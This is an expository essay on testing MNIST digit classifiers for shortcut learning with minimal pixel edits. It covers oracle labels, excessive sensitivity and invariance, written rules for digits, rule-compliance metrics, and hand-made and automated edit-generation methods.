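# Testing whether image classifiers follow class rules or dataset shortcuts with minimal edits to digits

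## Digits, classifiers and shortcuts

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten digits. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on a large collection of example images, and it is usually hard to tell from those numbers what rule it has learned. People therefore judge a classifier mostly by its accuracy, the share of right answers on images not used in training. But a classifier can score very well while relying on patterns that merely happen to accompany each class in one dataset. One way to check for this is a minimal-edit test, in which the experimenter changes a few pixels of an image and compares the effect on the classifier's prediction with the effect on the digit that people read.

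### MNIST and what a classifier returns

Such tests usually use MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that has been a standard benchmark since the mid-1990s. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a 28 by 28 grid of grey-level pixels, or 784 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1 (full ink).

*Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traced the MNIST digits to a larger collection from NIST, the US standards institute. In that collection, 2,000 Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and 500 high-school students wrote the test digits, which were considerably harder. The makers of MNIST wanted training and test digits to resemble each other, so they put digits from half of the students in each set and filled the rest of both sets with digits from the employees. They scaled every digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and placed its centre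 of gravity at the centre of a 28-by-28 frame.

A neural network takes the 784 numbers of an image x and returns ten numbers, one for each digit. A final step called softmax keeps each of the ten between 0 and 1 and makes them add up to 1, so they behave like probabilities (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). The predicted label, f(x), is the digit with the highest number. If a network puts 0.90 on "3", 0.08 on "5" and spreads the remaining 0.02 over the other eight digits, then f(x) = 3. The network has no eleventh output for "this is not a digit", so it labels even a scribble as some digit.

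Judged by accuracy, the usual measure, MNIST digit classification is nearly solved. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (2026) reports a best published accuracy of 99.91%, compared with an estimated human accuracy of about 99.8%.

### Why a matched test set cannot tell the rules apart

The class rule is what makes an image belong to its class. For an 8, the rule can be a description of parts, such as two closed loops one above the other, or it can be left to what people agree the image shows. The properties that the rule mentions, such as the loops, are the defining features. A classifier with 99.91% accuracy may have learned something close to the class rule, or a different rule that gives the same answers on these 10,000 images.

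Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with a toy problem in which a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three cues are enough to solve this problem: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Testing on images with the same layout cannot show which one the network uses. The network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance once the experimenters broke the link between position and class.

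Their taxonomy sorts the features a classifier might use by which images they work on. Some features are useless even on the training images; every digit contains some ink, so the presence of ink can't distinguish one digit from another. Overfitting features, such as a speck of dirt on one particular training image, give the right answer on the training images but fail on new images from the same source, so an ordinary test set exposes them. Shortcut features work on the training images and on a matched test set, but fail on images that differ systematically from both, called out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Intended features work on OOD data too. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on an accidental pattern in the training data and fails when that pattern is absent or altered.

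MNIST contains patterns of this kind. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the number of pixels brighter than one half. This count predicts "8" fairly well in MNIST, as much in the test set as in the training set, but it presumably has very little to do with whether a digit is an 8 across everything people might write.

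An experimenter can also make the problem extreme by planting a cue. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics* (2026), the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from the digits 5–9, and one coloured pixel in the upper-left corner always reveals the correct group. Training stops early once accuracy on images with the pixel stays above 99% and more than 45 points ahead of accuracy on the same images without it. A network that meets this condition classifies less than 55% of the clean digits correctly, barely better than chance, but a test set that kept the pixel would not reveal this failure. The same architecture reaches at least 95% when trained on clean digits, so it can learn the task.

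A larger test set does not help detect shortcuts if it comes from the same source. The original MNIST test set had 60,000 digits, of which 50,000 were lost and later reconstructed by Yadav and Bottou. A convolutional network (the standard design for images) with an error rate of 0.82% on the official test set had 1.08% on the reconstructed digits. This comparison helps check whether 25 years of reusing the official 10,000 digits had made scores on them too optimistic, but it does not test for shortcuts, because all the images come from the same pool of writers and went through the same processing. Yadav and Bottou also found a rounding error in the processing that leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. Although this offset is irrelevant to a digit's class, training on correctly centred digits gives substantially worse results on the standard test set. The offset is not itself a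 shortcut, since it does not single out any digit, but it shows that a good part of a score can depend on an accidental feature shared by the training and test sets.

The word "shortcut" has no single formal definition. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, distinguish three uses: a feature that fails when the data shift (the sense used by Geirhos and colleagues), a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes can overturn. The first is the natural choice for edited digits because the source of the original data would be unlikely to produce them.

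### The oracle label and two opposite failures

Geirhos and colleagues remark that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging. A test therefore has to label each edited image without relying on any classifier. The usual solution is an oracle, an idealised judge that assigns every possible image x its true label O(x). This label can also be "not a digit", written ⊥. In practice, the oracle label is the one enough human raters agree on.

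With the oracle in place, edits fall into two kinds. A class-changing edit turns x into an image x* that people read as a different digit. A class-preserving edit alters pixels but leaves the defining features, and so the digit people read, as they were. Suppose the classifier was right about the original image, so that f(x) = O(x). It can then go wrong in two opposite ways:

- Excessive sensitivity: f(x*) ≠ f(x) while O(x*) = O(x). The digit is the same and the prediction has changed.
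- Excessive invariance: f(x*) = f(x) while O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥. The digit has changed to another digit and the prediction is the same.

It is easy to avoid either excessive sensitivity or excessive invariance alone. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every image. No edit can change its prediction, so it has no excessive sensitivity, but it is as invariant as a classifier can be.

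A classifier that relies on a shortcut tends to show both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance, and Li and colleagues propose a measure of shortcut bias that combines the two. Suppose coloured digits fall into two classes, low and high, with red usually going with low and green with high, and a classifier looks only at colour. Each pair of images scores 1 if the classifier gives both the same label and 0 if not, minus 1 if the two truly belong to the same class. The classifier averages 0 − 1 = −1 on pairs with the same class but different colours, where it is always too sensitive, and 1 − 0 = 1 on pairs with the same colour but different classes, where it is always too invariant. The shortcut bias is half the difference between the two averages, here (1 − (−1))/2 = 1, the maximum. A classifier that went by the digit would score 0 on both kinds of pair. Minimal edits produce such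 pairs while keeping nearly everything else about the two images identical.

The condition O(x*) ≠ ⊥ matters because a ruined image has no new digit for the classifier to follow. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) alters small photographs until the objects become colour noise, and the classifier keeps its original label with almost full confidence. This is a real defect, but it differs from failing to recognise a new digit, because the right response is to give no label, and a classifier that must always pick a class cannot do so.

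Tramèr and colleagues also require x* to lie within a fixed distance of x. Without this limit, an 8 paired with any ordinary digit of another class that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would meet the definition of excessive invariance.

Excessive sensitivity drew attention first, from 2013 onwards, under the name of adversarial examples. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues introduced excessive invariance as its counterpart in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They could replace the visible content of almost any image without changing the network's output. The 2019 paper added human raters and small edits to MNIST digits, and Tramèr and colleagues gave the definitions above their present form in 2020.

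### How large an edit is

Papers in this literature often measure the size of an edit in two ways. Its ℓ0 size is the number of pixels it changes, and its ℓ∞ size is the largest change it makes to any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A grid of nine pixels with a vertical stroke down the middle can show how these measures differ.

| | Original | Add a faint hook | Grey everything slightly | Shift the stroke right |
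|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Middle row | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Bottom row | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| ℓ0 size | – | 2 | 9 | 6 |
| ℓ∞ size | – | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

The hook changes the digit and has the smallest ℓ0 size of the three edits. The shift only moves the vertical stroke, but it changes three times as many pixels. So neither number shows whether the digit has changed, and a cleverer formula is unlikely to fix this easily. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for any image x, every image of the same class is closer to x than any image of another class. With such a distance, one could label any new image correctly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so constructing the distance is as hard as solving the recognition problem itself.

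ℓ∞ size hides a further trap on MNIST. Consider a classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. Raising a background pixel from 0 to 0.4 has no effect on it whatsoever, and neither does fading an inked pixel from 1 to 0.6. People can see strokes at 0.4 perfectly well, though, and Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become the same image after rounding.

Adversarial training, the most common defence against excessive sensitivity, also uses these sizes. It repeatedly searches for the pixel change up to a fixed size (an ℓ∞ size of 0.3, for example) that does most to make the classifier wrong, then trains the classifier to give the original label anyway. A model trained this way is called adversarially trained, and a model with ordinary training and no special protection against pixel changes is called undefended. Adversarial training assumes that no change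 within the limit alters the digit, but this is false for MNIST at the usual limits.

### From a 3 to a 5 in twenty pixels

Tramèr and colleagues begin with an MNIST image x of a 3, which people and the classifier both label as a 3, so f(x) = O(x) = 3. A 3 and a 5 have similar lower bowls and differ mainly in whether the upper part comes down on the right or the left. Changing 20 of the 784 pixels, about 2.6% of the image, produces an image x* that people read as a 5, so O(x*) = 5. A classifier that follows the change will also predict 5 for x*, while one that still predicts 3 shows excessive invariance. They found this error in models with too much built-in resistance to pixel changes.

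The counterpart edit starts from the same 3 and changes a similar number of pixels without changing the digit, for example by slightly thickening the stroke. People still read a 3, so the prediction should stay at 3. The test needs both edits because a classifier that ignores all small changes would handle the second edit perfectly, and one that reacts to any change would at least never keep its old answer after the first.

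Digits suit this procedure for two reasons that mostly don't apply to photographs. First, people agree on their labels. When Tramèr and colleagues showed raters 100 unaltered test digits, all raters agreed on 98, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two. If raters disagree about an edited digit, the edit is therefore the likely cause. Second, changing a few pixels is enough to change the class. Automatically generated edits that aimed to change few pixels, and did change what people read, altered 25.9 pixels on average (their ℓ0 size). *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) describes an experiment where one model uncovers selected pixels of an MNIST image for a second network to identify, and identifying a single digit typically takes at least 30 pixels. A 25-pixel edit therefore changes little of the image, but it is not small relative to the number of pixels needed to identify the digit.

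The same simplicity limits how well digits represent other images. Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that MNIST is usually a poor choice for studying adversarial examples because, unlike in most vision problems, its pixels are nearly all black or white and its classes are well separated. They still chose it because it was the only dataset on which researchers thought they had nearly solved the problem of making classifiers resist small pixel changes, and a failure there would be hard to attribute to the difficulty of the task.

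## Stating the rule that makes an image a given digit

A minimal-edit test starts by stating the class rule the classifier should have learned, because that rule determines which pixel changes should change the prediction. For digits, the rule can come from a written description of parts, the agreement of human readers, or the program that produced the images. These sources nearly always agree on a neatly written digit, but they can disagree on the odd shapes that edits produce.

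### Where a class rule can come from

A written description lists the parts of a digit and perhaps how they fit together. Its main advantage is that an experimenter can use it to plan edits. If an 8 consists of two closed loops, opening one of them should stop the image from being an 8, while thickening the strokes should not.

The main difficulty is that people write digits in many ways. *Tropical Coordinates on the Space of Persistence Barcodes* (2016) sorts the digits by their loops: 1, 5 and 7 never have one, 0, 6 and 9 always do, 8 has two, and 2, 3 and 4 vary with the writer's style. Even the rule for 8 produces many errors when a program applies it. *Weighted Persistent Homology* (Bell, Lawson and colleagues, 2017) tests it on 42,000 MNIST digits. The program places a disc on every inked pixel and grows the discs, faster where the ink is stronger. Loops appear as the discs begin to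 touch and vanish as the discs fill them in, and a loop that lasts a long time is probably a real part of the digit. The program labels an image an 8 if the third-longest-lasting loop lasts less than half as long as the second. It found 3,430 of the 4,063 eights but also labeled 1,450 other digits as 8s, so about 30% of its 8s were wrong. Some of the error comes from how the loops are measured, since a version that ignored the strength of the ink found only 2,802 eights, but any written rule needs some procedure for finding a digit's parts.

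Two careful people can also write different rules. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025) treats 1, 4 and 7 as the digits that contain a line, while *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) adds 2 and 5. Formica and colleagues also assign parts by label, so every image labelled 9 counts as containing a circle, even if the writer left the loop open. This is harmless on ordinary test images, but it can't work on edited ones, because the edit may have changed which digit the image shows. Geirhos and colleagues argue that for complex problems the intended solution is mostly impossible to formalise, which is why people train on examples.

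Alternatively, an 8 can be defined as whatever people read as an 8. This definition covers shapes that nobody thought to describe, and it is close to what the labels already meant. Tramèr and colleagues take this view, and they want a classifier to match people's labels even on rare and unnatural images, provided that people can label them.

Relying on human raters leaves the rule implicit. Raters can report that an image has become a 5, but their votes don't show which pixels made it one, and every new image needs new votes. Their judgements also depend on the handwriting they are used to. Some Europeans write a 1 with an upstroke almost as long as its stem, which is easy to mistake for a 7, and some American 6s have exactly the same shape as some European 4s. Americans wrote the MNIST digits, so American readers seem the natural judges. Human agreement can also be the wrong standard. Geirhos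 and colleagues note that in medicine, people may want a classifier that improves on human judgement.

Synthetic data avoid both the votes and the vagueness because a program picks the class before drawing the image. Dankworth and colleagues generated their own examples of digit parts this way, with 1,500 images of each part. Their circles have radii of 4 to 12 pixels, and their semicircles are arcs of 150, 180 or 300 degrees. The program sets a sharp boundary between the two, but that boundary need not match how people classify the shapes. An arc of 300 degrees is five-sixths of a full ring, and many people would call it a circle with a gap.

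*Morpho-MNIST* (2018) offers a compromise by thinning, thickening, swelling or fracturing real digits with known operations. The experimenter then knows exactly what changed, although nobody has defined the digits themselves. A convolutional network scored 98.95% on plain digits and 95.33% on a set that mixed in swollen and fractured ones. Scoring the network this way assumes that the operations don't change which digit an image shows. A fracture through the loop of a 0 would break a written rule that requires a closed loop, but most readers would probably still see a 0.

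For real handwriting, it seems best to let human readers decide the label and to use a written description to choose the edits, though the description still has to be good.

### A list of rules for all ten digits

Dankworth and colleagues wrote rules for every MNIST digit, using six parts: curve, semicircle, circle, line, right angle and crossing. The rules are for a new kind of attack, which searches for small pixel changes that make a network break one. In fourteen of the rules, the digit implies its parts.

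| Digit | Parts the digit must have |
|---|---|
| 0 | circle |
| 1 | line |
| 2 | line and semicircle; line and curve |
| 3 | semicircle |
| 4 | line and crossing |
| 5 | line, right angle and semicircle; curve, right angle and semicircle |
| 6 | curve and circle |
| 7 | line and right angle; line, right angle and crossing |
| 8 | semicircle; semicircle and crossing |
| 9 | curve and circle |

Another seven rules go from a part to the digits that may contain it. A circle implies 0, 6, 8 or 9. A curve or a semicircle rules out only 1, 4 and 7. A line implies 1, 2, 4, 5 or 7, and a right angle implies 4, 5 or 7. Of the two rules for crossings, one allows only 4 and 7, and the other also allows 8.

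The rules in the table are necessary conditions. "Zero implies circle" means that every 0 contains a circle, but other images may contain one too. The same authors' rules for traffic signs are definitions because they hold in both directions. For example, a sign is a stop sign exactly when it is red and octagonal and carries the stop symbol. Such a definition is possible because stop signs follow a design specification, which handwritten digits lack.

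The list gives 6 and 9 identical conditions because it omits the loop's position, which is low in a 6 and high in a 9. Adcock, Carlsson and Carlsson (2013), in *The Ring of Algebraic Functions on Persistence Bar Codes*, recover this information by sweeping across the image from each side and recording when the loop appears. Dankworth and colleagues do not include position in their parts, and they trained their part detectors on drawings at many rotations and at shifts of up to five pixels, so the detectors learn to ignore position.

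The hierarchy of parts makes the list weaker still. Every circle counts as a semicircle and every semicircle as a curve, so "curve and circle" is equivalent to "circle", and 0, 6 and 9 all have the same rule. A classifier that labelled every 6 a 9 and every 9 a 6 would break as many rules as one that got them right. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces a family of failures to symmetries of this kind, where swapping two concepts leaves every rule satisfied.

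Suppose someone closes both openings of a 3, so that people read an 8, but the classifier still predicts 3. This prediction satisfies the rule for 3, because a circle counts as a semicircle. It breaks the rule that circles occur only in 0, 6, 8 and 9, provided that the detector finds the new loops. But a classifier that correctly switches to 8 can also break a rule, because one of the two rules for 8 requires a crossing, and the strokes of a closed-up 3 might touch at the waist without crossing. In that case, the right answer and the wrong answer each break one of the 21 rules.

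If the detector reports a crossing at the waist, the right answer fits the rules best, but an 8 still breaks the stricter crossing rule, which allows only 4 and 7. No 8 can satisfy the whole list. The paired rules for 7 and 8 look like alternative ways of writing each digit, which should be joined by "or", but the method requires all the rules to hold together. The list also doesn't count loops. Closing only one half of the 3 creates a circle, as closing both does, but doesn't make an 8.

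### A better rule for 4 and 7

A 4 and a crossed 7 can both contain a line, a right angle and a crossing, so a rule that tells them apart has to describe how the strokes connect. In this section, "stem" means the long stroke on the right.

- A 4 has a bar that meets the stem below its top, a stroke that runs from the top of the digit down to the left end of that bar, and no bar along the top.
- A 7 has a bar that runs along the top into the stem, and no stroke that joins the left end of a lower bar to the top.

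| Image | Lower bar | Left stroke down to that bar | Top bar into the stem | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed 4 | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| Open 4 | yes | yes | no | 4 |
| Plain 7 | no | no | yes | 7 |
| Crossed 7 | yes | no | yes | 7 |
| 4 with a small gap in the left stroke | yes | no | no | neither |

The new rule accepts both open and closed 4s because it doesn't require a loop. It also accepts a 4 whose bar stops at the stem, where there is arguably no crossing. It doesn't mistake a crossed 7 for a 4, because nothing links the lower bar to the top. Some writers begin a 7 with a short downward stroke at the upper left, which doesn't affect the result unless the stroke reaches the crossbar. If it does, it forms a closed box on a stem, which looks more like a 9, and the rule correctly classifies it as neither 4 nor 7. Turning a crossed 7 into a 4 therefore requires removing the top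 bar as well as drawing the left stroke.

The rule fails in the last row of the table, because people would still read a 4 if the left stroke had a one-pixel gap. Allowing small gaps would fix this, but someone would have to decide how small, and the only sensible way to decide is to ask people what digit they see. I expect most written rules for handwriting to have the same problem.

### Giving the right answers and using the right features

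Generalising to the class rule can mean that a classifier agrees with the oracle on images unlike its training data, which is behavioural rule-following. It can also mean causal rule-following, the stronger claim that the classifier internally uses the defining features to reach its answer, for example predicting 8 because the loops are closed.

A classifier can follow the rule behaviourally on every tested image without following it causally. For example, a classifier might separate 3s from 8s by checking two small patches on the left, where a 3 has its openings. It predicts 8 if both patches contain ink and 3 otherwise. Closing the openings to turn a 3 into an 8 puts ink in those patches, and reversing the edit removes it. Slightly thickening the strokes of a 3 leaves the patches mostly empty. With a sensible ink threshold, this classifier could therefore get all these images right without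 ever checking whether a loop is closed. One way to detect this shortcut is to add a blot to each patch of a 3 without touching any of the strokes. People would still see a 3, but the classifier would predict 8.

That extra image rules out only one shortcut. For any finite set of test images, a lookup table could give the oracle label on all of them and arbitrary labels on every other image. A real network is unlikely to be a lookup table, and well-chosen edits can make the remaining alternatives look contrived, but behaviour alone never proves that a classifier uses the defining features.

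I think the difference would stop mattering if the classifier agreed with people on every image anyone could draw. But nobody can test that, because even with only black and white pixels, there are 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. Knowing how a classifier reaches its answers helps predict what it will do on the images nobody tried.

A classifier can also rely on a written rule's defining features and still disagree with people. *A Topological "Reading" Lesson* (2019) describes a classifier that uses 28 measurements of shape, many of them sensitive to loops and breaks. Its accuracy is about 96%, similar to that of the same kind of classifier given the pixels directly. One of its mistakes is to label a 9 as a 4 when the 9's top loop is not quite closed. The classifier uses loops as the written rule suggests, but the rule is wrong for this image.

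### Rule compliance

Dankworth and colleagues try to examine the network's reasoning more directly. They leave the network unchanged and train a simple linear classifier on its internal activations to detect each part. They then check every rule on every image, using the detected parts and the predicted digit. Rule compliance is the fraction of these checks in which the rule holds.

The authors distrust this measure and do not use it as their main result. In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. A rule about circles therefore counts as satisfied whenever the detector finds no circle, so a rule that never applies gets a perfect score.

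Suppose the detectors used for the digit rules never find any part. All seven rules that start from a part then hold automatically. The fourteen that start from a digit also hold, except for the one or two about the digit that the network predicts. If the network predicts all ten digits equally often, it breaks an average of 1.4 of the 21 rules per image and scores 93.3%, even if every prediction is wrong. Dankworth and colleagues report compliance from 92.6% to 98.7% for five ordinary MNIST networks. These figures may involve graded detections and so aren't strictly comparable, but most of the score seems to be automatic.

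Their experiment with traffic signs shows the same problem with a planted shortcut. They pasted a coloured rectangle of 5 by 5 pixels into each training image, with a different colour for every class, and then tested the networks on the original data. A vision transformer trained this way had an F1 score of only 0.132 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect) but a compliance of 0.869. The same architecture trained without the rectangles had an F1 score of 0.917 and a lower compliance, 0.827. Choosing by compliance alone would therefore have favoured the network that had learned the colours.

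Low compliance is also hard to interpret because the detectors make mistakes. On the synthetic drawings, the detector for crossings had an F1 score of 0.913 in one MNIST network and 0.540 in another, so a broken rule may just mean that the detector missed a part. Even a perfect detector shows only that the network contains information about a part, not that it uses this information to choose the digit, which causal rule-following requires. Retraining with the attacks had some success against the planted rectangles, but that is separate from whether compliance measures reasoning.

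### When the training data fit more than one rule

All of this assumes that there is a fact about which features define the class. When two features always occur together in the training data, as in the stars and moons example from Geirhos and colleagues, the data cannot determine which of them defines the class.

The company Aligned AI built the HappyFaces benchmark around this problem. Its labelled images show smiling faces with the word HAPPY written across them and unsmiling faces with the word SAD. A classifier trained on these images must then classify an unsmiling face marked HAPPY. The correct answer is "sad" if the task is to recognise emotions and "happy" if the task is to read text, but the labelled images don't show which task is intended. The benchmark therefore requires an algorithm to produce two classifiers, one for each feature. The algorithm may also use unlabelled images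 in which the face and word sometimes conflict. Once it has produced both classifiers, a person can choose between them by labelling a single conflicting image.

More data of the same kind would not help. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) points out that when an unintended feature is completely correlated with the label, some classifiers with no error still rely on that feature.

Supplying correct rules does not always remove the ambiguity either. Neurosymbolic models use a neural network to recognise concepts and explicit logical rules to turn those concepts into an answer. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases where such a model predicts accurately and satisfies the rules but misidentifies the concepts. Suppose a model is trained on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with their sums, and the pairs are always 2 + 3 = 5 and 2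 + 4 = 6. It could read every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2 and every 4 as a 3, and still get both sums right, because 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. For MNIST-Half, a task of this type with four rules, *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) counts three digit assignments that satisfy every rule, only one of which is intended.

The natural reply is that people fix the intended class, and the data only convey it. A 3 is a 3 because readers share a convention, and that convention does not become ambiguous when a dataset omits the cases that would reveal it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly distinguishes intended goals from the goals that trained systems appear to have learned. One of its examples is a pneumonia detector that had in effect learned to predict which hospital or X-ray machine a scan came from, which counts as an error only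 because somebody wanted to detect pneumonia.

I think the reply is correct and justifies scoring edited digits against what people read. But it also limits which errors can be counted as the classifier's fault. A network that uses the word instead of the face is still consistent with its labels. The experimenter knows something that is missing from the training set, and has to add it with images in which the features vary separately. Dankworth and colleagues did this when they trained traffic sign detectors. Real octagonal signs all say STOP, so the team generated impossible signs, including a blue, diamond-shaped stop sign, to let the detectors learn shape, colour and symbol separately.

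An experimenter who sees the predictions before stating the rule can always find some feature that the network didn't use and call it the defining one. Writing down the rule before making any edits prevents this, as does leaving the final label to readers who haven't seen the predictions.

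## Making small edits that change the digit

Once the class rule is written down, the experimenter can start editing images. The experimenter should not use the classifier under test to decide which edits to keep, and this condition rules out many published methods.

### Editing by hand

The simplest way to make a class-changing edit is to draw it by hand. Tramèr and colleagues built an image editor that works pixel by pixel and limits the size of the edit. One of them then altered 50 random MNIST test images until each seemed to show another digit.

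How a person edits the digit depends on the kind of limit. Under an ℓ0 limit of 25, they can change up to 25 pixels, each of which can go from blank to full ink. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, they can change all 784 pixels, but they can't raise a blank pixel above 0.4 or fade a fully inked one below 0.6, so they have to draw new strokes in grey while fading the old ones. People do this well because they know which strokes matter. At the 0.4 limit, handmade edits changed which digit readers saw far more often than automatic ones did.

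The weakness of hand editing is that it depends on one person's judgment. Someone who has just turned a 3 into a 5 knows what the image should show, so they may see a 5 where everyone else sees a badly written 3.

People also edit more than they need to unless something stops them. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, gave 42 computer science students 50 MNIST digits that a convolutional network had misclassified. The students saw the network's label and the correct one, then drew or erased ink to help the network label the digit correctly. Half of them had "normal" instructions, which only asked for changes, and the other half had to make "the smallest possible changes needed". Four algorithms designed to find an edit that corrects the network's answer also edited the same 50 digits.

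The students who were asked for the smallest changes made smaller edits than the other students. Their edits still changed the images more than those of three of the four algorithms, by both the sum of all pixel changes and the straight-line distance between the original and edited images. The fourth algorithm redraws the digit with a generative model, and its edits were about as large as the students' or larger. Delaney and colleagues made these comparisons after averaging all the students' edits of each digit into one image. An average image is never further from the original than the individual edits are on average, so the gap between the students' individual edits and those of the three algorithms was at least as wide.

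With the extra ink, the students tended to produce typical, well-formed digits. A measure of the network's confidence in them averaged 0.94, compared with 0.33 to 0.66 for the algorithms' digits. Three of the algorithms made changes so slight that the results were poor examples of the intended digits.

The students turned unclear 5s into clearer 5s, so the true class stayed the same and the study doesn't show how small a class-changing edit people can make. It does suggest that asking for small edits is not enough and that the editor should enforce the limit. A session of 50 digits typically took about 20 minutes, or 24 seconds per digit, although working under a tight limit probably takes longer.

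It also found that the students added ink more often than they erased it. Turning a 3 into an 8 takes extra ink and turning an 8 into a 3 takes less, so people who choose their own edits might mostly turn 3s into 8s. The edited digits would then usually have more ink than the originals, and a classifier that only measured ink could appear to follow the class rule. Assigning equal numbers of edits in each direction avoids this.

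### Searching for the nearest digit of another class

Tramèr and colleagues also automated the edits, without using any of the classifiers they meant to test. Human labels are expensive, so they wanted one set of edits that would serve for every classifier. Their method finds a real digit of another class that nearly coincides with the original and copies over only the pixels that matter. The version that aims for a small ℓ0 size works as follows.

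1. Take all the training images whose label differs from the original's, leaving out the 20% that are least typical.
2. Make many altered copies of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels horizontally or vertically, shearing it (slanting it sideways) up to 20%, and resizing it up to 50%.
3. Pick the copy that differs from the original in the fewest pixels. This copy is the donor.
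4. Mark every pixel where the donor and the original differ by more than 1/2.
5. Group the marked pixels into clusters.
6. Apply every possible subset of the clusters to the original, which gives a set of candidate edits.
7. Rank the candidates with a class-conditional generative model, a network that has learned what images of each digit look like and can score how likely a candidate is as an image of a given digit.

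The altered copies matter because two digits can have nearly the same shape but share few pixels if one leans or sits lower in the frame. Aligning them first removes differences that have nothing to do with the class. This step assumes that the alterations don't change the digit, so the rotations stay small, because a half turn would make a 6 into a 9. In their earlier paper, Jacobsen and colleagues claimed only that small alterations of this kind are less likely than the pixel edits to change the digit. Human raters later checked the assumption.

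In one example, the original is an 8, and the nearest training image of another class is a 3. Once aligned, the 3 lies almost on top of the 8, and the remaining differences form three clusters. Only one cluster matters for telling a 3 from an 8. The clusters have eight subsets, from none, which leaves the original 8, to all three. One candidate fails because people would still read it as an 8. Another looks like a 3 but also adds pixels along the bottom that a 3 doesn't need. The best candidate looks like a 3 without those extra pixels.

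Successful edits changed 25.9 pixels on average, with a median of 25. Dropping the superfluous clusters halved the number of changed pixels, so copying every marked pixel would have changed roughly 50. Each edit took minutes to compute, so a person using the pixel editor may well be faster. Nearly all of that time went to alignment, though nobody had tried to speed up the program.

The search typically fails by producing an edit that doesn't change the digit people read. Only a little over half of the finished edits did change it. The ranking step is also not fully neutral, because the generative model was trained on MNIST too. If 8s in MNIST tend to have a certain amount of ink, the model may rank candidates with that amount higher, and the edit then includes this accidental pattern as well as the defining features of an 8. Finally, the search needs a dataset in which it makes sense to compare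 images pixel by pixel. Photographs of cats, for example, rarely line up well enough for this.

Because step 4 keeps only differences above 1/2, every edit of this kind has an ℓ∞ size above 0.5. Adversarial training on MNIST usually covers changes of up to 0.3 or 0.4, so these edits fall outside the range in which an adversarially trained model is supposed to keep its prediction. Testing the model within that range requires a different kind of edit.

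The ℓ∞ version is simpler. It builds the same altered copies but looks for a donor only among digits that tend to give convincing results, so that a 1, for example, always becomes a 7 or a 4. It then moves every pixel of the original towards the donor's value, as far as the limit allows. Where the two digits disagree completely, the pixels end up like this:

| ℓ∞ limit | Old stroke (1 in the original, 0 in the donor) | New stroke (0 in the original, 1 in the donor) |
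|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Below 0.5, the old strokes remain darker than the new ones. Both digits are visible, and many readers still see the original. The edit has no clusters to prune and always uses the whole allowance, including on pixels that don't affect the class.

### Edits chosen by the classifier's response

Many more methods come from research on counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change for a classifier to give a different answer. Delaney and colleagues put the number at over 100. These methods are often much faster than the search above, and some produce very realistic digits.

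Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, swap regions between two images, such as one that the network labels a 3 and another that it labels a 5. Partway through their MNIST network, each image is a 4 by 4 grid with 20 numbers per cell, and each cell corresponds to a patch of the picture. The method tries replacing each of the 16 cells of the 3 with each of the 16 cells of the 5, a total of 256 possible swaps. It keeps the swap that most increases the network's score for 5, and repeats this until the prediction changes. On average, this took 2.67 swaps and 15 millionths of a second per image.

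The 2.67 swaps are not comparable with 25.9 pixels, because each swap replaces a sixteenth of the grid. The swaps also take place inside the network, so the edit that changed the prediction is not an image that anyone could label. Goyal and colleagues show composite pictures with the patch pasted in, but only as illustrations.

Other methods adjust the pixels directly. In *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026) minimise a sum of penalties. One penalty disappears once the classifier gives the desired label, and the others keep the edit small. They point out that penalising only the number of changed pixels tends to produce isolated dots with no recognisable shape. One of their remedies is to penalise each pair of changed pixels with a weight of 1 − exp(−d²/8), where d is the distance between them. The weight is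 about 0.12 for neighbouring pixels and about 1 for pixels ten apart, so a compact stroke receives a much smaller penalty than the same number of scattered dots.

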